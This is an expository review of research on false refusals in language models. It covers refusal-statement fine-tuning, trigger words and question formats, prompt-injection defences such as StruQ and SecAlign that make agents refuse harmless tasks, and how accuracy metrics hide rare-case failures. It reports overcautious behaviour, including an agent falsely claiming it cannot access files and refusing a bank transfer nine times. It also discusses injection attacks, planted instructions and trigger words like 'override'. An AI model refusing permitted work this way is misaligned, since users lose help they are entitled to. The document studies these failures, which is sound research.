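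In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar benefit. They fine-tuned 15 base models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests, answering the harmful requests with a standard refusal, either with or without a reason before it. With reasons written by GPT-4, Llama-2-70B's compliance with the safe XSTest prompts rose from 0.64 to 0.96, while its compliance with harmful prompts stayed at or near zero. Adding a reason also delays the refusal, so this comparison, unlike Kim and Kim's, can't separate the effects of the two.

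The neutral prefix addresses another possible explanation, which is that the refusal statement may have taught false refusals directly because some of the 256 requests are not really harmful. One is to describe what happens if you put a fork in a microwave. The training answer opens with a refusal, but the rest answers the question well by explaining that the metal can spark and start a fire.

Kim and Kim replaced the refusal in front of the rationales with "Thank you for asking!" The fork answer is still good with this opening, and no example contains an apology. Llama's compliance still fell from 0.71 to 0.44, nearly as low as with the refusal statement. Qwen's fell less, from 0.65 to 0.54. So an opening can cause false refusals even when it contains no words of refusal.

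The most likely reason is that the polite phrase works as a label, since in training it introduces the answers to harmful requests. When Kim and Kim asked the resulting model how to fix a cracked pipe, its reply contained a thank-you, a warning that working with pipes can be dangerous, and a recommendation to call a plumber. The model trained on plain rationales gave instructions for using epoxy putty. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) describes how developers create such a label deliberately, by training a model to put a special marker before every refusal. After training, the marker makes a refusal very likely to follow. Training a model with "Thank you for asking!" on the ordinary answers as well would help to confirm this explanation, because the phrase would no longer distinguish the two kinds of answer.

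To test whether exact repetition is necessary, Kim and Kim replaced the original statements with 15 refusal sentences they wrote by hand, in styles from formal to sympathetic. Llama and Mistral then refused fewer harmless prompts, but Qwen improved only a little on XSTest and Gemma not at all. Mistral's compliance with harmful AdvBench requests also rose from 0.01 to 0.10. No model did as well as it had without a statement.

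This is a weaker test of repetition than it appears, because it compares two degrees of variety. Fifteen sentences shared among 256 answers still recur about 17 times each, and the models made ten passes over the data. The original statements also varied, because the rewriting had kept each reply's own refusal where there was one. The comparison suggests that rewording refusals is a poor substitute for removing or moving them.

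### Statements tied to one word

In another test, Kim and Kim examined whether the refusal statement makes a model more cautious in general or ties refusal to particular words. They chose five words that often appear in harmful requests (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and made one version of the training data for each. In each version, only the answers to requests containing that word, about 51 of the 256, included a refusal statement. The other answers contained only rationales. Kim and Kim then tested every model on 50 harmless queries for each word.

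Attaching the statement to "shoot" lowered Llama's compliance with harmless "shoot" queries from 0.88 to 0.72 and left it at 0.80 for "drug" queries. The table averages such changes over all five words. The second column covers queries containing the word attached to the statement in training, and the third covers queries containing one of the other four words.

| Model | Fall for the chosen word | Fall for the other words |
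|---|---|---|
| Llama | 13.6 points | 2.5 points |
| Mistral | 19.6 points | 5.1 points |
| Gemma | 19.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen | 14.8 points | 6.7 points |

Compliance fell considerably more for the chosen word in every model, so much of the effect is specific to that word. If the statement only made models more cautious, the two columns would be about the same. Some of the effect is still general. Llama's compliance with harmless "money" queries fell from 0.60 to 0.36 when the statement accompanied "money", but it also fell to 0.42 when the statement accompanied any of the other words, so the word-specific part of the drop is three queries out of 50.

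The design also makes the word unusually informative because, among the harmful requests, the word determines exactly which answers contain the rejection statement. In ordinary safety data, nearly all harmful requests receive such a statement, so no single word is as informative, and the model may learn a mixture of cues. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) reports that models also reject harmless queries that are close in meaning to innocent phrases from harmful training requests.

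### The first token

Kim and Kim also measured the entropy of the first token in the models' answers, or how uncertain the models were about it. For harmful AdvBench requests, Llama's average was 0.04 after training with statements and 1.11 after training on rationales alone. Assuming natural logarithms, 0.04 corresponds to giving a single token more than 99% of the probability, and 1.11 to choosing among about three equally likely tokens.

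A model trained to open every refusal in much the same way will unsurprisingly be sure of how to open one, so the result for harmless prompts is more informative. On XSTest the averages were 0.25 and 0.84, while on ordinary instructions they were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.76. The statement made the model's openings more fixed mainly when a prompt sounded harmful.

The first token of an answer can indicate what kind of answer will follow. In *Do Stop Me Now*, Kainan and Zychlinski (2025) used only the first token's probabilities to sort chats into refusals, greetings, thanks and ordinary conversation, with more than 99% accuracy for three small models. They labelled the chats by type of prompt, so the method may partly detect harmful prompts rather than refusals. But some harmless prompts also produced probabilities similar to those for refusals, such as a request to translate a sentence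 that the user had forgotten to include, which a model can't fulfil.

Kim and Kim used token attribution to find out which words in a prompt influenced the opening. They replaced the model's numerical representation of one prompt token with that of a blank space, measured how much the first-token entropy changed, and repeated this for each token. They inspected the results by hand for 79 XSTest prompts. After training with statements, the influential tokens were isolated risky words in 48 cases, words with little meaning in 24, and words relevant to the request in only 7. After training on rationales alone, they were relevant in 78 of 79 cases. Results on OKTest were similar.

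These figures suggest that the statement leads models to react to a word like "kill" without taking into account the words after it, such as "a Python process". They are less direct evidence than the keyword test, which changed the training data and counted the resulting refusals. The figures depend on someone's judgment of which words are relevant, and a change in entropy does not necessarily turn an answer into a refusal.

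### Length, reasoning prompts and more data

Answers with only a rationale averaged 361 characters, compared with 89 for bare statements, so they might teach more just because they are longer. To test this, Kim and Kim cut each rationale to its first sentence, which reduced the average to 98 characters. Llama's compliance on XSTest was 0.74 with these short rationales and 0.71 with the full ones, and the other models changed little, so length does not explain the difference.

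Adding "Let's think step by step" to the test prompts did not help either. After training with statements, Llama scored 0.39 without the phrase and 0.41 with it. Si and colleagues had more success with released chat models, using a prompt designed to make the model reflect before answering. Their prompt raised the compliance of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model from 0.52 to 0.68. Kim and Kim's short cue may have been too weak to displace an opening that the model had learned as the standard response.

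Methods that adjust a finished model while it generates text helped more, but not enough to undo the effect of the training. Kim and Kim applied the methods of Shi and colleagues and of Cao and colleagues to the Llama model trained with statements. Its XSTest compliance reached 0.50 and 0.52, well below the 0.71 achieved by training on rationales alone, without any adjustment.

The result might have been peculiar to small data sets, since the experiment used only 256 safety examples. Kim and Kim repeated it with up to 2,048, and bare statements lowered compliance further as the number of examples grew. Llama's compliance with harmless XSTest prompts fell from 0.48 with 256 examples to 0.32 with 512, 0.24 with 1,024 and 0.16 with 2,048. With rationales alone it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, so adding refusals without the stock sentence did not make this model more likely to refuse harmless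 prompts.

Compliance was less steady in the other models. With rationales alone, it fell from 0.68 to 0.60 in Gemma and from 0.65 to 0.54 in Qwen as the safety set grew, though both still did far better than with statements. After rationale-only training on 512 examples, Mistral failed to reject 12% of the harmful MaliciousInstruct requests and Gemma 11%. Both rates fell to 4% with 2,048 examples.

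The pattern also appeared without fine-tuning. Kim and Kim put a few example exchanges in the base Llama model's prompt. The model complied with 52% of the XSTest prompts when the example refusals contained a refusal statement and a rationale, and with 81% when they contained only the rationale.

### How far the result reaches

The grading probably exaggerates the effect. For harmless prompts, Kim and Kim told the judge model to count an answer as a refusal if it contained any apology, disclaimer or ethical caution, even if it then gave the information. When asked how to shoot a goal in football, one of their models apologised for having no physical abilities and then offered tips, which counts as a refusal under this rule. Training on apologies produces more answers of this kind, so part of the gap may come from how the models phrase their help rather than from how often they withhold it.

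The size of that part is uncertain. Röttger and colleagues, who recorded partial refusals separately, found that one version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe XSTest prompts and partially refused another 21.6%. Kim and Kim's rationale-only Llama model scored 0.71 on XSTest, and 0.81 under the laxer standard they used for harmful requests, but they compared the two standards only for that model. They also found that the judge agreed closely with people on that model's answers (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.81 out of a possible 1). This check does not show how well the judge handles the half-apologetic answers that models trained with statements would give more often.

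Random variation between training runs is a smaller concern. Scores on some unrelated tasks changed a lot between versions. Qwen solved 76% of the GSM8K maths problems after training with statements and rationales but 69% after training on rationales alone, while Gemma improved from 59% to 65%. Differences of a few points elsewhere may therefore mean little, but a gap of 24 to 32 points in the same direction in all four models is much harder to attribute to chance. Kim and Kim also found the gap in models with 2, 3, 70 and 72 billion parameters.

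Kim and Kim tested no model above 80 billion parameters, and all of their models learned to refuse from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Commercial assistants go through much longer training, which can also reduce false refusals in other ways. In Kim and Kim's tests, Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 85% of the safe XSTest prompts, more than any of their Llama versions, and with only 7% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 4% of those in MaliciousInstruct. Its training data are not public, so nobody outside Meta can check how its developers worded the refusals. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) studies larger systems, comparing a model trained to refuse with a matched one trained under a different safety method. Because the experiment replaces the whole safety objective, it cannot show how much a stock refusal opening contributes.

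## Which features of an input set off rejection

Kim and Kim chose which words to tie to refusal. Usually nobody chooses the trigger, so researchers have to work out from the finished model's behaviour which feature it responds to and which training examples are responsible. Changing one input feature shows what the model responds to but not where it learned the response. Finding that feature in the training data shows only that the model could have learned the response there. Retraining the model on altered data gives the best evidence.

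### Question format

Murray and colleagues trained new models to test whether the 250 false-invention questions caused Tülu 3's denials. They varied how many training examples denied a false claim, such as that Watt invented the airplane, and how many correctly answered a question about a true one. They then asked each model about true inventions and counted the denials.

Removing false claims and adding true ones each made these denials rarer. The effect of adding true claims is more informative, because it leaves the number of denials in the data unchanged and only stops the form of the question from predicting the answer.

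Murray and colleagues also varied the number of false claims in a training mix that left out the rest of CoCoNot, about 10,700 prompts that teach other kinds of refusal and correction. Without those prompts, the models denied true inventions less often, so the narrow rule about inventions seems to build on a broader habit of contradicting users. In every case the models still denied more than 90% of the false claims, so teaching them to correct people did not require the false denials.

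The experiment doesn't show exactly which feature sets off the denial. All 250 questions share a topic and a form, so the trigger could be the words "When did X invent Y?" or the topic of inventions. Asking the same models "In which year did Franklin come up with the lightning rod?" would help to tell these apart.

Claude Haiku 4.5's mistakes with sums show that the way a question is written can change the answer even when the sum stays the same. The model always answered "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Is (2+5)=7?" or "Is two+five=seven?" It also always answered "no" to "Is 2+5≠7?", where "no" is correct, so changing "=" to "≠" made the statement false without changing the answer.

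Even here, format only partly explains the rejections. Murray and colleagues asked Haiku the plain question for a grid of small numbers. It rejected most of the sums, but tended to accept those in which the two numbers were equal or the first was twice the second. A rule based only on the form of the question would treat 4+4 and 4+5 alike. It is hard to say where this pattern comes from without the training data.

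### Single words

In an automated search for misplaced behaviour, Murray and colleagues found that Tülu 3 refuses a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13. They searched the training data for the phone's name and found several examples of responses declining to give its technical details. Apple released the phone in 2021, and the underlying Llama model has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so missing information is unlikely to explain the refusals. The model seems to have linked refusal to the phone's name instead of to requests for confidential information. This evidence is weaker than that from the invention experiment because Murray and colleagues didn't retrain the model without those examples.

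Li, Yu and colleagues looked for words that trigger rejection in models defended against prompt injection. Words such as "override" and "sudo" (a command that runs a program with administrator rights) are common in attacks, so a defended model might reject any text that contains them. The researchers compared three versions of each harmless prompt: the original, one with a trigger word added, and one with a control word added. The control word was a random technical term of similar length and the same part of speech. They included it because any added word can make a sentence odd, and the oddness alone might cause a rejection.

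They report that the control words did not raise rejection, but give no figures for them. Their figures compare roughly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts with 113 others that each contain three trigger words, and the two sets may also differ in other ways. The table shows how often each system rejected a harmless prompt. StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model to ignore planted instructions. The last two rows are separate filters that screen a prompt before a model receives it.

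| System | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 0.7% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| Mistral, undefended | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ProtectAI filter | 13.8% | 53.9% |
| Lakera filter | 9.1% | 58.5% |

Li, Yu and colleagues say that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, but the prompts contained three trigger words, and the rises of 40 to 50 percentage points occurred in the two filters. On the same 113 prompts, the fine-tuned models rejected between 3 fewer and 14 more than their undefended versions. The researchers asked each language model whether a prompt was an injection attempt and counted "yes" as a rejection, so these weren't refusals in the usual sense.

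They also deleted the trigger words from the 113 prompts, which comes closer to a matched-pair comparison. ProtectAI's rejections fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words account for most of its difference between the two sets. Lakera's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%, so something else about those prompts must explain most of its difference. Two other filters rejected about two thirds of the ordinary prompts, and more than three quarters of the 113 even with the trigger words deleted, so they are closer to rejecting every prompt than to reacting to particular words.

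A word may also trigger rejection only in combination with other words. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) used 61 harmless passages of technical documentation containing words like "ignore", "override" and "bypass". About half of the passages concerned security.

| Model | Refused, other subjects | Refused, security subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 21 of 30 | 22 of 31 |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 1 of 30 | 14 of 31 |
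| Mistral with SecAlign | 2 of 30 | 20 of 31 |

With StruQ, the model refused text containing a word such as "ignore" whatever the subject, including a passage on how to ignore spaces when comparing two versions of a file. With SecAlign, such a word was rarely enough on its own to cause a refusal. The model accepted advice on overriding a timeout setting but refused advice on bypassing certificate checks while developing software.

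Li and Zhao selected these passages to show this kind of failure, so the totals exaggerate how common it is. The difference between the two columns is more informative, but some of the SecAlign refusals may reflect the fact that bypassing a certificate check is riskier than changing a timeout. Kim and Kim's keyword experiment remains better evidence about the effect of single words.

### Position in the prompt

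Defences against prompt injection can teach a model to ignore the end of a prompt. *SecAlign* (2024), which introduced one of these defences, builds its training examples from an ordinary instruction dataset. It takes an instruction with accompanying data and adds an instruction from another example to the end of the data. The model learns to prefer an answer to the original instruction over an answer to the added one.

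*Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) gives an example in which the user asks for a recipe and supplies the word "Omelette", followed by the question "What are the origins of yoga?" The right response is the recipe alone. A model can get this right by ignoring instructions that arrive inside data, which is the rule the developers want, or by ignoring whatever instruction comes last. If the planted instruction is always last, the training examples fit both rules.

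The preferred answer gives the recipe and leaves out yoga without stating a refusal, so the training links the last position to getting no response.

Li, Yu and colleagues tested for this by putting two unrelated, harmless questions in one prompt and scoring the answers separately. The table gives their results for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Their "refusal rate" counts every response from which they could not extract an answer, including empty and garbled ones, so "no answer" is a more accurate label.

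| Model | No answer, 1st question | No answer, 2nd question | Correct, 1st question | Correct, 2nd question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 55.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% | 45.5% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 29.9% | 19.1% |
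| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 30.8% | 3.8% |

The best-known of these figures, 90% for Llama with StruQ, is harder to interpret than some of the others. The Llama prompts had the first question in the user's message and the second in a separate slot labelled "input", which this kind of defence reserves for untrusted data. The system message asked for both answers, but a model trained to ignore instructions in that slot was arguably doing what its developers wanted.

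The Mistral prompts had no such slot. Both questions were in the same block of instructions, and nothing marked the second as untrusted. The defended models still left 62% and 90% of the second questions unanswered, so the effect does not depend on the slot. In a test with five questions per prompt, Mistral with StruQ answered far less often from the second question onwards, while the undefended model answered at a steady rate. Similarly, in the two-question test on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the defended models left 4% to 14% of first questions and 34% to 74% of second questions unanswered.

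Chen and colleagues showed where the models' response to these features came from by changing the training data. They fine-tuned one version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with the planted instruction always at the end and another with it at the beginning in 45% of the examples, keeping the other training choices the same. They tested both versions on harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools such as a file reader or a bank account on a user's behalf.

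The version trained with the instruction always at the end completed 15.5% of the tasks, and the version trained with varied positions completed 84.5%. In one task, a user asked the model to read a file of landlord notices and adjust the rent payment. The system message already contained several instructions, so the user's request was the last one in the prompt. The first version returned an empty answer, while the second called the file-reading tool.

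Factors other than position also affected the score. The undefended model completed 59.8% of the tasks, and removing a harmful shortcut can't explain why a defended model would do better than that. The target answers mattered too. In both versions above, the original model had written them. When Chen and colleagues varied the position but used answers by an older model, text-davinci-003, the score was again 15.5%. With answers by GPT-5, it was 57.7%. Varying the position therefore helped a great deal with one set of target answers, but that change alone can't be expected to add 69 points.

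### Unfamiliar topics

Li, Yu and colleagues also propose that defended models badly handle topics that the defence data did not cover. They tested this by measuring average accuracy on MMLU, GPQA and AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Defence | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6% | 23.3% |
| StruQ | 12.8% | 12.1% |
| SecAlign | 22.4% | 10.1% |

The losses range from 9 to 19 points, but they are poor evidence that an unfamiliar topic sets off rejection. A wrong answer isn't a rejection, and the researchers didn't count refusals in this test. They also give no scores for familiar topics, so we can't tell whether the loss is larger on unfamiliar ones. AIME adds no information because every model scored zero on it, with or without a defence.

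The training topics were also probably not narrow. Li, Yu and colleagues describe the defence data as mostly security-related, but *SecAlign* takes both the original and the planted instruction from a general collection that includes ordinary subjects such as recipes and the history of yoga.

These losses are most likely the position effect again. The paper describes the topic test as using single questions, but five of the six averages match, within rounding, averages of the scores from the two-question test. In that test, Llama with StruQ scored 60% on MMLU questions placed first and 5% on those placed second. The topics were the same in both positions, so they cannot explain the difference.

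Chen and colleagues' results support this reading. Their model trained with the planted instruction in varied positions scored 85.9% on MMLU and 48.0% on GPQA, close to the undefended model's 86.3% and 50.0%. The model trained with the instruction always last scored 82.1% and 38.9%. Both models' training data covered the same topics, so a lack of training on biology or law can't explain the second model's lower scores.

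### Agents that fail at the first step

A single rejection can make an agent fail a whole task of several steps, whereas a chat model that rejects a question leaves only that question unanswered. Li and Zhao gave defended models 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks and recorded the first action they took on each. At that point, an agent has received only its instructions, a list of tools and the task, so it hasn't read any outside text that could contain an attack.

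| Model | Valid first action | Refusal | Unusable output | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 with Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, undefended | 97.9% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 23.7% | 5.2% | 71.1% | 14.4% |
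| Mistral with SecAlign | 53.6% | 46.4% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

Li and Zhao summarise this as a failure rate of 47–77% for defended models, against about 3% for undefended ones. The range excludes Chen and colleagues' Meta-SecAlign, which failed at the first step in only 5% of tasks. An agent can fail because it rejects the task or because it can no longer do it. Li and Zhao conclude that defence training destroys an agent's basic competence, but the table suggests that StruQ and SecAlign caused different problems.

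With SecAlign, every failed first step was an explicit refusal. In one task Li and Zhao describe, the user wants to find a quarterly report. The system message says the model has tools for listing and reading files, but the model replies "I cannot assist with accessing files". This is a false refusal, and the model's statement about its tools is wrong.

The training answers are a plausible cause. In Li and Zhao's data, one file contains an order to delete everything, and the preferred answer begins "I cannot execute instructions from file contents". The original method would have preferred an answer that lists the files, as the user asked. Li and Zhao's version attached a refusal statement to prompts about files, banking and travel, which are also the subjects of the test tasks. The 2025 method, Meta-SecAlign, trains on ordinary answers, and the model trained with it never refused at the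 first step. This comparison is only suggestive, because the models also differ in other ways, such as where the planted instructions appeared in training.

StruQ mostly produced output that the agent program couldn't use. A format mismatch could explain this, since StruQ trains a model on text with special tags, while the program was built to read plain commands. Li and Zhao removed the tags before reading the output and checked the remaining failures by hand. They found malformed commands and text that broke the required structure, but also some refusals. They give no counts, so "unusable output" includes an unknown number of refusals.

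Llama with StruQ could still use tools, though. It started with a valid action in only 22 of the 97 tasks but completed 78, so it must have recovered from a failed first step in at least 56. It completed 40 tasks within two steps, which left at most one step to recover in each. The first-step measure may therefore have counted some usable output as invalid.

Mistral with SecAlign shows the opposite pattern. It began 52 tasks with a valid action but completed only one. In a banking task, it checked the balance correctly, then rejected the user's request for a transfer by answering nine times that it could not proceed with financial transactions. Completion rates are harder to interpret than first steps, however. Li and Zhao added an attack-like phrase to about 30% of the tool results, so some later steps also contained triggers. Even without the defense, Mistral finished only half of the tasks.

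The defended models also show signs of a more general loss. In the test with two MMLU questions, the defended Mistral models answered nearly every first question but got only about 30% right, compared with 45.5% for the undefended model. Llama's accuracy on first questions fell by 8 and 13 points. Rejection can't explain these losses, since the models did answer. Li, Yu and colleagues also found that Llama with StruQ wrote shorter answers to MMLU and GPQA questions. If it worked through fewer steps before choosing an answer, it would make more mistakes without refusing anything.

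"Rejection" fairly describes SecAlign's effect on these agents and at least part of StruQ's. The empty answers in Chen and colleagues' test are more accurately described as "ignoring the request". The same base model completed most of the tasks after a different round of training, so defending it did not have to cause these failures.

### Is it unfamiliarity that models reject?

Most of the triggers above fit a model that reacts to familiar cues rather than one that rejects inputs because they are unusual. They are forms, words or positions familiar from training that appear in cases where the right answer is different. If the model is reacting to such a cue, moving the input further from the training data should make rejection less likely, because it weakens the cue, whereas the same change should make rejection more likely if the model rejects unusual inputs.

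Murray and colleagues ran such a test on Tülu 3 by placing other exchanges before the question about a true invention. All the additions lowered the rate of false denials, whether or not they were related to inventions. Even when the added exchanges were denials of false inventions, the rate stayed well below that for the question alone. The training questions had stood alone, so a question in the middle of a conversation looks less like them. The Franklin question is therefore unusual only in that its claim is true, and its familiar form seems to set off the denial.

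*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* varied the distance from the training data more gradually. GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests to keep only their innocent content. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests before safety training on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers, and 71% afterwards. GPT-4o then produced three further versions, each less similar to the original. The trained model refused 71% of the close paraphrases, 64% of the versions missing one detail and 45% of the loosest versions. Rejection became less likely with distance, as one would expect if it depended on resemblance to the training requests.

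The clearest evidence that unfamiliarity itself can set off rejection comes from the trivia experiment by Kang, Wallace and colleagues, in which the model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar. They also trained models to judge whether an answer to a question was correct. In one version, all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, and in another they were all incorrect. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model increasingly judged answers correct and the second increasingly judged them incorrect. A model therefore learns to reject unfamiliar inputs if most of its unfamiliar training examples ended in rejection, not because unfamiliarity inherently favours rejection.

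In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked 12 models short questions about famous, obscure and invented Polish people and places. In every model family, the internal activations contained a signal that separated real names from invented ones before the model began to answer. Only Gemma-4-12B tended to refuse questions about unfamiliar names. Qwen3-14B, for example, gave confident, made-up answers about little-known people.

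Brzezinka then changed the familiarity signal in Gemma by adding a fixed vector to the activations at one layer. Shifting the signal towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known names from 24% to 100%. Shifting it the other way lowered refusals for unknown names from 73% to zero. The names stayed the same, so the signal must have affected the refusals, although the change could also have disrupted the model's memory of the facts. Declining to describe an unknown person is normally justified caution, not a shortcut. It becomes a false rejection when the signal is low for someone the model does know about. This may also happen without intervention, since the famous athletes Gemma refused to describe mostly had a weaker signal.

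A refusal alone does not show whether unfamiliarity or a sign of harm set it off. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared matched prompts and found that both kinds of refusal share an internal commitment to refuse. They differ clearly only in the model's last layers, where knowledge-based refusals are linked to signals about knowledge and safety-based refusals to signals about what is acceptable.

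One result does not clearly support either side. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* trained the unprotected Llama model on refusals together with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The resulting model refused 96% of the school maths problems in GSM8K, compared with 57% of a set of general user requests. The maths problems contain hardly any harmful vocabulary, and the original model had refused none of them. The trained model seems to reject whatever differs from the requests it has learned to accept.

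But the researchers then replaced the Alpaca examples with 248 harmless ones derived from the harmful requests, and the model refused only 1% of the maths problems. The new examples, which included requests about filing cabinets, are unlikely to have made school maths more familiar to the model. A better explanation may be that the harmful requests differed from the Alpaca instructions in some incidental way, such as phrasing or layout, and that the maths problems happened to resemble the harmful requests in that respect. The 248 new examples had the same phrasing as the harmful ones but a different answer, so the model could no longer use phrasing to decide what to refuse. Qwen2.5 refused only 30% of the same problems after the Alpaca training, which suggests that the rule a model learns also depends on what it had already learned.

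## Why automatic scores rise while rare cases fail

Developers usually judge a fine-tuned model by an automatic score, which a program computes without a human reading the outputs. The score is normally an average over a test set. Rare cases contribute little to the average, so a rule that gets all of them wrong can still raise it.

### Accuracy on the 1,000 records

The office rejected 790 of its 1,000 applications, so always rejecting gives a majority baseline of 79% accuracy. A model that rejects every unusual application and judges ordinary ones with 90% accuracy gets 490 of the 500 unusual applications right and 450 of the 500 ordinary ones. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but it wrongly rejects all 10 unusual applications that deserved acceptance.

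Suppose the model judged every kind of record with 80% accuracy before fine-tuning, so it accepted 8 of those 10. After fine-tuning, it makes 98 more correct decisions on the unusual applications that deserved rejection and 50 more on the ordinary ones, but 8 fewer on the unusual ones that deserved acceptance. Overall accuracy rises from 80% to 94%, while accuracy on the rare cases falls from 80% to zero.

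A model without the shortcut can even score lower than one with it. The table compares the two rules above with a model that is 90% accurate on every kind of record. For ordinary records, we assume this accuracy is the same for rejected and accepted applications.

| Measure | Always rejects | Rejects the unusual | 90% accurate throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 94% | 90% |
| Recall, rejected applications | 100% | 96% | 90% |
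| Recall, accepted applications | 0% | 86% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 91% | 90% |
| Unusual acceptances found | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Recall is the share of records with a given outcome for which the model gives that outcome. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls, so the 210 accepted applications count as much as the 790 rejected ones. A model that always rejects scores 50%, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy barely reflects the shortcut, because the 10 unusual acceptances are a small part of the 210. The shortcut model does well on the other 200, so it still scores a point higher than the model that finds 9 of the 10.

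The failure becomes obvious only when the developer also splits the records by the cue. The shortcut model's recall is then 90% for both ordinary groups, 100% for unusual rejections and 0% for unusual acceptances. To make this split, the developer must already suspect that being unusual matters. Ten unusual acceptances are also too few for a precise estimate. A model that gets a quarter of such cases right on average has about a 6% chance of getting all 10 wrong.

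If half of the office's future unusual applications deserved acceptance, the shortcut model's accuracy on those applications would fall from 98% to 50%, and its overall accuracy from 94% to 70%. The model that is 90% accurate throughout would stay at 90%.

### Text similarity

When a model writes its decision as text, developers often compare the text with a reference answer. Two common measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences the two texts share.

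Suppose the office's stock rejection earns a similarity of 1.0 on every rejected application and 0.2 on every accepted one. A model that copies it every time averages

0.79 × 1.0 + 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.83

A second model might decide all 1,000 applications correctly but phrase each answer in its own way. If each answer scores 0.6, its average is well below that of the first model, which decides nothing.

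The similarity of 0.2 holds only if acceptances read quite differently from rejections. If every acceptance said "We accept this application because it meets the requirements.", the stock rejection would contain 8 of that sentence's 10 tokens, counting the full stop. Always rejecting would then have a similarity of 0.8 on accepted applications and average 0.96 overall.

Kmainasi, Shahroor and Al-Ghraibah (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict the Outcome of Judicial Decisions?*, fine-tuned small LLaMA models on judgments from Saudi commercial courts. They evaluated the outputs with measures including BLEU, ROUGE and a language model's ratings of qualities such as coherence, legal language and clarity. A judgment in favour of the wrong party can score well on all of these, so high scores are weak evidence that the model predicted the outcome correctly.

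### Court decisions

The Swiss court data come closest to the office example. In *Analyzing Bias in Swiss Federal Supreme Court Judgments*, Wehnert, Ertas and De Luca (2025) fine-tuned a legal version of the language model RoBERTa on 59,709 cases to label cases by outcome. Dismissals made up 76% of the training cases and 81% of the 17,357 test cases. The researchers used class weights, which make errors on the rarer outcome count more in the training loss.

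The model can process only 512 tokens at a time, so in three runs it received a summary of the facts. In another run, it received the facts in chunks, and the majority prediction across the chunks became the prediction for the case. The first row of the table is calculated from the outcome shares, and the other rows show the results of the runs.

| Model | Accuracy | Recall, dismissals | Recall, approvals |
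|---|---|---|---|
| Always dismisses | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Summaries, first run | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Summaries, second run | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Summaries, third run | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Chunks | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.48 |

As accuracy rises, the share of approvals the model finds falls. The most accurate run found about 800 fewer of the 3,331 approvals than the least accurate one, and it was no more accurate than dismissing every case. A developer who chose among these models by accuracy would pick the one that misses the most approvals.

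These four were also the "successful" runs, which Wehnert and colleagues define as those where the model no longer chooses dismissal automatically. This implies that in some of the discarded runs it still did. Such a run would have had an accuracy of 0.81, as high as any they kept. They also considered accuracy when combining the chunks' predictions, and broke ties in favor of dismissal because it was the more likely outcome.

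*Swiss-Judgment-Prediction*, which introduced the data, instead gives results in macro-F1. The F1 score for an outcome combines recall with precision, the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all outcomes. *The Judge Variable* (2025), a study of French child custody rulings, uses macro measures so that a model gains less by defaulting to the most common outcome. The best model in *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* reached a macro-F1 of about 68–70% in German and French. A model that dismissed every case would score about 45% on the test cases that Wehnert and colleagues used, so the best model had learned something that accuracy would hardly show.

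However, macro-F1 has the same weakness as balanced accuracy. On the office's records, the model that rejects every unusual application would score 0.91, while the model that is 90% accurate throughout would score only 0.86. The second model wrongly accepts more unusual applications that deserved rejection, which lowers its precision on acceptances.

A low accuracy can be more impressive than a high one, depending on the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. In *ClassActionPrediction*, Semo, Bernsohn and colleagues (2022) predicted the outcomes of American class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many. Plaintiffs lost 50.8% of the cases, so the researchers considered plain accuracy sufficient. Their model reached 63% and human legal experts 53%. The model scored 12 points above the majority baseline, whereas the Swiss model, with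 81%, only matched its own baseline.

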